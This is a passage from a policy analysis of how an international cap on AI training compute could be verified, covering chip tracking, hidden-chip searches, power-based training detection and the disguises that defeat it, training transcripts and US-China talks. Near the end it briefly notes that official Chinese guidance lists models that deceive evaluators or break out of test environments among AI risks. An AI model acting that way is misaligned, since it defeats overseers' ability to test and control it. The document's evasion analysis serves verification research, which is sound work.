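Delay measurements would help against the methods in the smuggling cases. A replica server could not answer the challenge, and a chip running in China could not answer quickly enough. But a chip cannot respond while it is in a crate, so the method reveals little during shipping and storage, as Avellar and Grunewald note. Smugglers could also keep a chip offline after delivery. The authority would therefore have to treat a missing response as a reason to inspect, even though some of the chips that don't respond would be broken or in a warehouse.

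### Chip tracking in American law

The United States may soon require some form of tracking for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. The defence bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

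The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to choose a tracking or inventory mechanism and require it on advanced chips sent abroad. The House committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts location checks by software or "periodic" audits at the customer's site. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for regularly scheduled audits. The Super Micro indictment supports this objection.

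The committee's version gives the department a year to introduce the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. More advanced mechanisms might take about four years. This version also allows, but does not require, the government to record the location and user of every exported chip. Even a full record would omit chips that stay in the United States, which China would presumably want any treaty to cover.

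In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his account, which Nvidia has not confirmed.

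Nvidia's later actions make it harder to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends operating data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The software can also confirm cryptographically that a Blackwell or Vera Rubin chip is genuine.

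The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, around 0.5% of the world's frontier chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how it will verify locations during audits. A chip's location also does not show who is using it over the internet, a gap that a separate American rule addressed in November.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Even perfect tracking of new chips would miss those that companies have already bought. Most of these would enter the control regime through declarations made when states joined the agreement. The authority would check these declarations against sales records, company documents, building permits and electricity use to look for undeclared chips.

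Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how many chips can be traced through public sources. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has identified the facilities that hold about 3 million of them (15%). That share would probably be higher if Epoch AI had also looked for smaller sites. Ownership is easier to trace, and Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

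Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of those 4.5 million too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. A site with a million H100s would need about a gigawatt of power, so nobody is likely to hide all the missing chips in one place. For an agreement with a low cap, the worry is that the missing chips could supply many small clusters, since a million H100s would be enough for more than 4,000 clusters of 230.

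Satellite images can reveal large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove about 10 megawatts of heat, although its building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, but only 3% of other commercial buildings do, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out.

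Smaller facilities use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures and the time each facility would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at half its peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide above this power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 2.3 days |
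| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Air-conditioning units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 | 8 months |

The 10-megawatt boundary comes mainly from one test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence for a precise limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. Still, the cooling equipment is a good physical reason to expect satellites to do much worse below about 10 megawatts.

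Other methods also work less well for small data centres. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show the same ordinary chillers, and both need permission to fly over the country. Electricity companies could report unusually large customers, but a 100-kilowatt data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and millions of other businesses each use about as much power.

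These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Informants could reveal facilities that do not stand out from above. Anyone who buys, installs or repairs the chips might report them. The United States Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, that would reward people who report chip smuggling (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). But small sites have fewer potential informants because they employ fewer people.

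An authority could use satellites for much of the enforcement of a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but to enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP it would depend mostly on sales records, declarations and informants. If it succeeded in tracking new chips, finding the hidden stock would become easier over time, because nobody could add to that stock and the old chips in it would gradually fail.

### Small clusters joined over a network

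An evader could try to avoid registration under Scher's draft by keeping each of many clusters just below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents and connecting them over the internet. In such distributed training, the sites train one model together, each working on a different part of the data and regularly exchanging updates with the others. Internet connections are much slower than the links inside a data centre, and developers have usually considered them impractical for training. Harack, Trager and colleagues nevertheless assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that distributed training will become almost as efficient as training at a single site, and conclude that inspections must cover small data centres too.

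The draft, which came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), already forbade such networks. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the ban was hard to enforce, because each site would look legal on its own. If inspectors found one, its owner could deny any connection to the rest.

This is why the institute added the memory limit to its definition of a cluster. A site must now register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because the chips must hold the model and the intermediate results of training. Slower chips can have as much memory as an H100, so under the old rule a site could have had many of them, with far more than 1,280 gigabytes in total, without exceeding the limit on capacity. The new rule allows fewer chips at each site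 without registration.

MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. MIRI says such an operation would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks it highly unlikely that an evader could hide all this from informants, inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies.

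That seems plausible for a frontier-scale model, but less so for one just above the draft's cap. If distributed training lost no efficiency, the 230 H100s that can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would fit into 15 unregistered sites. Real losses would require more sites, but perhaps not so many that informants would be sure to expose them. MIRI also relies on the parties finding a very large share of existing chips at the start, so that few remain for an evader to collect. Up to a million chips may be unaccounted for, so the first round of declarations and searches would have to account for chips much more completely than public sources can now.

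## Checking what known chips are used for

Inspectors still have to find out what the chips in a registered data centre are calculating. Training a model and running one use the same basic arithmetic, so nobody can tell them apart by looking at the hardware. Reading the code would need almost no new technology, but the code, data and weights of an advanced model are valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments might one day guard them as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Most proposed methods therefore try to rule out a forbidden training run while revealing as little else as possible.

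### Accounting for chip time

The operator of a data centre can show that it followed the rules without proving what every chip did, as long as the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. In this method, called "compute accounting", the operator registers each job and inspectors confirm as many jobs as they can. The inspectors then compare the total with what the chips could have done at full use.

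A lower cap requires inspectors to account for more of a site's chip time. Since 64 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year, inspectors enforcing that cap at a site with 10,000 H100s would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time. For a cap of 10²⁵, they would need to account for about 94%. The whole site could not reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so under that cap inspectors would mainly need to check that its chips were not being used together with chips at other sites.

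Even an honestly reported total is hard to check. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run that nominally takes 10²⁵ FLOP may take 1.5 × 10²⁵ as a result. An operator who falsely claimed to have repeated calculations would have 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to spare, five times the cap in Scher's draft agreement.

### Inspectors, cameras and code

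Cameras are the simplest equipment for this job, and five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include tamper-proof ones. Although data centres already use security cameras, inspectors would install their own and point them at the racks to record whether anyone adds, removes or opens a chip or changes the cables. The recordings can confirm that the hardware matches the declaration, but they show nothing about the calculations the chips perform.

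To check what the chips are used for, inspectors could ask to read the code. They would have to make sure that the code they are shown is the code actually running, which is difficult when the operator controls the machines. The operator, in turn, would worry about spying. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors live at the site and have only limited contact with their home country. Escorts from the host country, who have accompanied nuclear inspectors for decades, could go with them.

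Inspectors might need to see the code only occasionally. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that inspectors read the code while the operator runs a permitted job, and record the chips' power use and network traffic. They would then compare later measurements with that record and ask to see the code again only if the pattern changed. This would be harder to fool than a general-purpose test, but operators who often update their software would have to let the inspectors back in each time.

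### Detecting training from power use

Training uses power differently from inference. It needs about three times as many operations per token, and it also updates the weights, which mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory and briefly uses less power. In a large cluster, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls regularly.

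Three studies from 2026 tested whether these patterns are enough to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used telemetry, which consists of readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine kinds of chip. A classifier trained on these records identified training with 98.2% accuracy.

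They then spent five rounds disguising training runs and retraining the classifier to catch them. On new kinds of disguise, it still caught at least 99.6% of training that used several chips. When the evader had studied its inner workings, the classifier caught only 43% to 87% of single-chip runs with an unfamiliar disguise.

The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work. If that rate held in a real data centre, 10,000 chips doing permitted work would produce around 300 false alarms. More seriously, the operator controls the software that reports the readings, so a dishonest operator could send readings recorded during permitted work instead. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method needs hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

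An inspector's own sensor would avoid that dependence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for language models that were not in its training data. The weight update was especially easy to recognise because it causes a short, deep dip in power.

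They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The improved classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an added rule that checks for the dip. These results are good, but they come from one chip. In practice, inspectors would need physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence at the site.

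A meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a sonar method that tracks a signal as its frequency drifts. Given five minutes of data from a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

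Only one of the eight disguises tested hid most of these five-minute periods. Its strongest form hid up to 73% of them, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of the runs that used it. The disguise also makes learning less efficient. In a test with a very small language model, the operator needed 93% more compute to get the same result, and 267% more with another form of the disguise.

All the power data in this study are simulated. The training simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. Other work can produce a regular rhythm, such as a large batch of inference jobs or a non-AI program that repeats a cycle. An alarm would therefore justify inspecting the site but would not prove a violation.

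The extra compute needed to disguise training would matter much less to a government breaking a low cap than to a company racing to train a frontier model. With 10,000 H100s, a disguise that required 93% more compute would extend a run of 10²⁴ FLOP from 2.3 days to about four and a half. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that a state could tolerate training 20% more slowly to make the work look like inference.

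Network traffic could provide separate evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job. The best taps would need access to the fast links next to the chips, and manufacturers would have to redesign hardware to provide it. Taps further away are easier to fit but capture less, and they are useless if the operator encrypts the traffic and does not share the key.

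The cost of monitoring depends on how precise the measurements must be. Small margins of error might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise, and a low compute cap allows little error.

### Training transcripts and re-running

Power readings can at best show that training took place. Inspectors need records to confirm which model the chips trained. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep a training transcript with everything needed to repeat a run: the code, the data, the settings and regularly saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

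The operator has to submit the whole transcript before it learns which parts the inspectors will check. The inspectors choose a segment at random, load the checkpoint at its start, repeat the training for that segment and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two need to match only approximately, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. A clear mismatch means the chips did not do what the operator declared.

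Inspectors do not have to repeat the whole run. If a fraction f of the segments is false and they re-run n segments at random, their chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 H100s spent 100 days training a permitted model. At half their peak speed, the chips perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. A secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 2.3% of the total, so 2.3% of the transcript would be false. If the inspectors re-run 130 segments, their chance of catching the operator is

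1 − (1 − 0.023)¹³⁰ ≈ 0.95

For a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 23% of the transcript would be false, and 12 segments would give the same chance.

If each segment covers an hour, the transcript has 2,400 segments, and re-running 130 of them takes about 5% of the original compute. With ten-minute segments, re-running 130 takes less than 1%, but the operator has to store six times as many checkpoints. The weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B occupy about 810 gigabytes, so 14,400 checkpoints would take up nearly 12 petabytes.

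The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every false segment they re-run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an operator might fabricate checkpoints for training that never happened, and that inspectors would need further tests to catch this. If inspectors recognised only half of the false segments they re-ran, they would have to re-run about 260 segments instead of 130.

Inspectors could check inference in a similar way, by rerunning a model on recorded inputs and comparing its outputs with the recorded ones. Without this check, an operator could describe secret training as inference. However, operators would have to keep records of what their users asked, which creates a privacy problem that training transcripts mostly avoid.

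### A data centre that both sides trust

Inspectors need somewhere to re-run the segments. The operator will not send its weights to a rival government's computers, and the inspectors cannot rely on a result from the operator's own machines. The proposed solution is a small data centre that both sides have checked and that releases only answers to agreed questions. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme for regulating AI work in data centres. Its two main requirements are a jointly checked facility of this kind and new hardware, built only for verification, in the data centres under inspection.

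Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the security between the two sides. The inspecting side supplies and guards the chips so it can trust the results. The operator's side controls the room around them. It limits outgoing data, searches people as they leave and may shield the room against radio signals.

Each re-run's output can be limited to "pass" or "fail", so 130 re-runs would reveal at most 130 bits of information, while the weights of Llama 3.1-405B contain about 6.5 trillion bits. The remaining danger is that someone smuggles data out through a hidden device or a bribed guard. Companies already face that risk in their own data centres, but here the people with access would include a rival state's staff.

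Each side may also distrust the chips. If the trusted data centre uses the same type of chip as the operator, the manufacturer could have hidden a flaw in it that changes the results. The inspectors could have the operator convert its code to run on hardware they trust, then check that the results roughly match. This would be slow and would not reproduce every calculation exactly.

### Limiting the links between chips

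A data centre could instead arrange its chips so that they cannot take part in a large training run. Chips in a large run constantly exchange updates to the weights, while a group doing text inference needs only to receive questions and send answers. Inspectors could therefore divide a site into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones to everything else. They would use cameras and inspections to confirm that nobody had changed the cables, and would not need to see any code.

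If each pod could send at most one megabyte a second, it could still send 250,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes a token. A full set of updates for a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, at 16 bits per parameter, is about 810 gigabytes and would take more than nine days to send. Normal training would require sending such a set at every step.

Each pod can still train a model by itself. Running at half their peak speed, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months and 10²⁵ in five years. Pods of this size would work well under a high cap, but Scher's draft agreement would need smaller pods or additional checks.

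The limits would also affect permitted work, because images and video need far more bandwidth than text. Better distributed training methods could make the limits less effective by letting pods exchange updates less often or in compressed form. Scher and Thiergart still consider link limits among the most effective options if governments need verification soon, because existing equipment could enforce them.

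### Secure chips and attached modules

Chips could also monitor their own use. Many already have secure boot, which is meant to ensure that they start only with system software approved by a chosen authority, usually the manufacturer. An agreement could require software that records each job and signs the record with a secret key stored in the chip. Inspectors would receive a certificate that particular code and data produced a particular model. The chip could also block forbidden jobs, or stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence.

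A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties combine secret data inside a chip and see only the output of a program that both have approved. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to test an AI model for safety without revealing confidential information.

Certificates from the chips themselves would give inspectors the most direct evidence of what a chip did, but current chips are probably not secure enough to withstand skilled attacks by states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security features of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. If H100s turned out to be insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United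 States and China would also hesitate to rely on certificates from each other's chips.

A separate security module would avoid some of these problems. In one version of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) proposed by Petrie and colleagues, a small processor sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could count the chip's operations, check its memory against the register of declared jobs, or encrypt its messages so that only permitted chips can read them. This simple processor would be easier for both sides to inspect than an entire AI chip, and operators could add it to chips they already own. If the enclosure was secure enough, the module would work even if inspectors did not know where the chip was.

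Any mechanism that can disable a chip could also be used as a weapon. A foreign authority might withhold licences during a crisis, or a hacker might block them. Baker and colleagues mention two remedies. One is to require several parties to approve any shutdown. The other is to let the operator's own side issue the licences while inspectors watch without a veto. A military would accept the second more easily, but inspectors could not stop a violation they saw.

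### When training looks like inference

Most of these checks depend on training looking different from inference. Reinforcement learning makes the two look more alike, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at problems, which is inference. Training on a token takes only about three times as many operations as generating one, so if a model generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, 77% of the operations are inference.

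An operator using this method would produce a misleading power signal without trying to. The disguises that were hardest to detect in studies by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp also mixed a little training with a lot of inference. A building-level meter would probably work poorly too, because long periods of generation would interrupt the rhythm it is meant to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

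Limits on the links between pods would help somewhat. Separate pods could generate attempts and send them as text to the pod that does the training, but the new weights would have to travel back over the slow links. Chips that can only do inference would leave a similar gap, because an operator could still use them to generate the attempts. Such chips may not exist yet. Some companies sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report says a determined state might be able to train models on them.

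Re-running handles this problem better, because it tests whether the chips did the declared job, whatever that job was. A transcript could include the generated attempts as well as the weight updates, and the agreement could count both towards the cap. The same records might show whether an operator was doing forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes this use among five checks on declared chips. However, inspectors would again depend on transcripts, and therefore on a trusted data centre of a kind that nobody has had to build before.

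### What is ready now

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Keeping training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on links between chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Switching chips off | High | Under 1 year |
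| Comparing power and network use with approved jobs | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that can only do inference | Medium | 1 to 4 years |
| Re-running parts of a transcript | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| FlexHEGs | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

Developers could therefore start keeping transcripts almost immediately, but confidential checks of them might be years away. The methods available soonest rely on physical access, while those that protect secrets best need new hardware or a trusted data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect a FlexHEG module attached to existing chips could be ready in under two years, and building equally strong security into the AI chips would take three to five years.

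Harack and colleagues seem more pessimistic than Scher and Thiergart, who think that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon. Harack and colleagues classify rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable if governments introduced them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Much of the disagreement is about access. Harack and colleagues assume that verification must also cover military and intelligence work without exposing it, whereas Scher and Thiergart allow for governments frightened enough of AI to accept intrusive inspections.

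Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but expect that states could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. They give no dates. They recommend combining several independent methods, so that an operator who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The three 2026 experiments on power use are a step towards this, although none tested a full-scale data centre.

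### Switching the chips off

Under Scher's draft agreement, inspectors who cannot establish what some chips are doing can require the operator to switch them off. Inspectors would meter the site, and perhaps use thermal cameras, to confirm that the chips had no power from the main supply or backup generators. They would not need to learn anything about the operator's software.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown a reliable last resort, since the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. They therefore expect declared chips to remain controllable as the cap falls, although control would become more expensive. That seems right for shutdown and for secure modules, which apply to each chip separately, but less convincing for power meters and sampled re-runs. If inspectors could account for 95% of the running time of 10,000 H100s, the remaining 5% would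 equal 500 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks.

Shutdown also leaves expensive equipment idle, since 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each cost $300 million. Cutting the power to a whole building would also stop any hospital records or banking systems that ran there, so Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips away from important non-AI computers. Switching off only the chips whose work inspectors cannot verify would reduce these losses and give operators a reason to accept closer monitoring. But a chip without power would work again once reconnected, so inspectors would have to keep checking the power supply and the building for as long as the restriction lasted.

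## Whether governments would agree and enforce the limits

Inspectors can meter a data centre or repeat part of a training run only if a government lets them in. A cap on training compute would need the agreement of at least the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. By the end of November 2026, they had agreed to talk about AI accidents and to keep people involved in military decisions, but had not agreed to limit AI training.

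### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat this as a foundation for wider agreement on military AI, though they warn that problems of verification and trust complicate any arms control talks. The two governments held no more official AI talks before May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart them.

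In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026), they agreed to hold regular talks on AI, and the United States proposed that each country notify the other of problems. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that after Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and planned talks for November.

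The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA (2026), and officials relied on direct contact between senior figures. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the channel as agreed only in principle, with its scope and operation unclear. On 20 November, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar notes in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

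Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, but China's official account of the meeting describes no specific mechanism. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

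Unofficial proposals from American and Chinese experts have also focused on accidents. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, summarises recommendations published in September by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. The recommendations grew out of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson argued that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed a ban on AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

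These ideas come from crisis management between nuclear powers. The term "nuclear safeguards" usually refers to inspections of material and equipment, but Reuters reports no recommendation to inspect chips or limit compute. Neither government has publicly endorsed the recommendations.

### What each side would gain and lose

A cap would make the United States' lead in AI much less valuable, because American companies could no longer use their extra hardware to train larger models. Trump told reporters in September that the country was ahead by at least a year, and Epoch AI attributes only about 6% of the world's frontier AI chips to China. But a cap would also make the United States safer from dangerous models, whether built in China or by its own companies.

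Under a cap, China would give up the chance to overtake the United States and would have to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. But the cap would also stop the United States, which has far more hardware, from pulling further ahead, and China could ask for access to American chips in return.

The level of the cap affects which country does better. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, Chinese laboratories could keep training larger models until they reached the same limit as American ones, so the American lead would shrink. Under a cap of 10²⁴, if everyone could keep using existing models, as in Scher's draft agreement, American companies would keep systems that Chinese laboratories could not legally train models to match. Both countries would give up more useful technology under the low cap, but the United States would lose less of its lead, so China would have more reason to prefer the high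 one.

People also disagree about how large the American lead is. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Chinese models would match his company's Mythos within six to twelve months. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the best American models. A country gains more from a freeze if it expects to lose its lead soon than if it expects to keep it.

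Even within the American government, officials draw different conclusions from the country's lead in AI. Bessent said in May that the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead". In September, Trump cited the lead as a reason not to open American AI up to China.

All of this assumes that a more capable model is worth having. If both governments believed that such a model would probably escape human control, neither would see any value in building it first, and each would want a cap that the other obeyed. The main difficulty would then be proving compliance. Official Chinese guidance already lists self-improving models, and models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, among the risks of AI. Trump, however, has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". As long as either leader believes that, he will think a cap means giving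 up an advantage.

### Support and opposition

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips. In an interview, he called a speed limit on AI progress a longer-term aim that would be very difficult to achieve.

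His nearer-term proposal would place independent evaluators inside each laboratory, with continuing access to training. Checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. The proposal sets no compute cap, so it avoids having to choose a number of FLOP, but it depends on tests that can reliably detect those capabilities.

David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump on AI, rejected a slowdown because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He added that China had already refused one. His claim about verification is too broad, since it applies much more to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP than to one of 10²⁷, which satellites could help enforce. A better reason for doubt is that Beijing might not admit inspectors at all.

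China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the ministry was rejecting Amodei's framing of the issue and had not taken a position on any particular way to slow development. Because the essay combined slower development with measures to preserve the American lead, Zhao expects Beijing to judge the proposal by its competitive effects as well as its safety benefits. According to a social media account linked to Chinese state media, substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies.

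Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at Biden's National Security Council, thinks China will not negotiate in good faith. He says that in earlier exchanges, American experts wanted to discuss safety while Chinese experts wanted to discuss export controls. That is evidence about China's priorities, but a government with fewer chips would probably raise export controls even if it took the risks seriously. A better test would be to offer to relax export controls in exchange for inspections and see whether China accepted.

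### The November rule on remote access

Despite the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, Chinese companies could apparently still rent them in other countries. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, BIS issued an interim rule to stop this. The rule mainly requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is based in China or has its ultimate parent there. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under United States arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

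The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 H100s

The count covers a single data centre or several that share resources or workloads. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already provided such access have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. The rule excludes computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

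The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files monthly reports listing the parties, the destination and the type and number of chips. BIS will decide applications case by case and is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

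The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS now says its restrictions have covered such services to Chinese companies since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk, of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Hindustan Times that the rule was a major step but would depend entirely on enforcement.

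### Export controls and a reciprocal cap

Export controls restrict China's access to hardware but leave American companies free to train models of any size. They also do little to limit individual training runs. At half their peak speed, 750 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the licence threshold and still train a model that Scher's draft would ban. With a licence, it could use more chips. A reciprocal cap would apply to both countries and, unlike the November rule, would require someone to check what the chips were calculating.

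The controls provide some of the tools a cap would need. Data centres must find out who ultimately owns their customers, and the monthly reports could become part of a chip registry. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But the American records go only to the US government, and China would also want to inspect chips in the United States.

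Allied cooperation has the same limitation. On 15 November the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, in which the United States and nine partners promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Its framework covers supply chains and infrastructure but does not limit how much compute the signatories may use for training. The partners are the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, did not sign. A day after the announcement, Singapore was on the BIS list of high-risk destinations.

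Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" and dividing countries along ideological lines. On 17 November, China threatened countermeasures against the BIS rule. In September, Xiao had recommended that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before AI talks.

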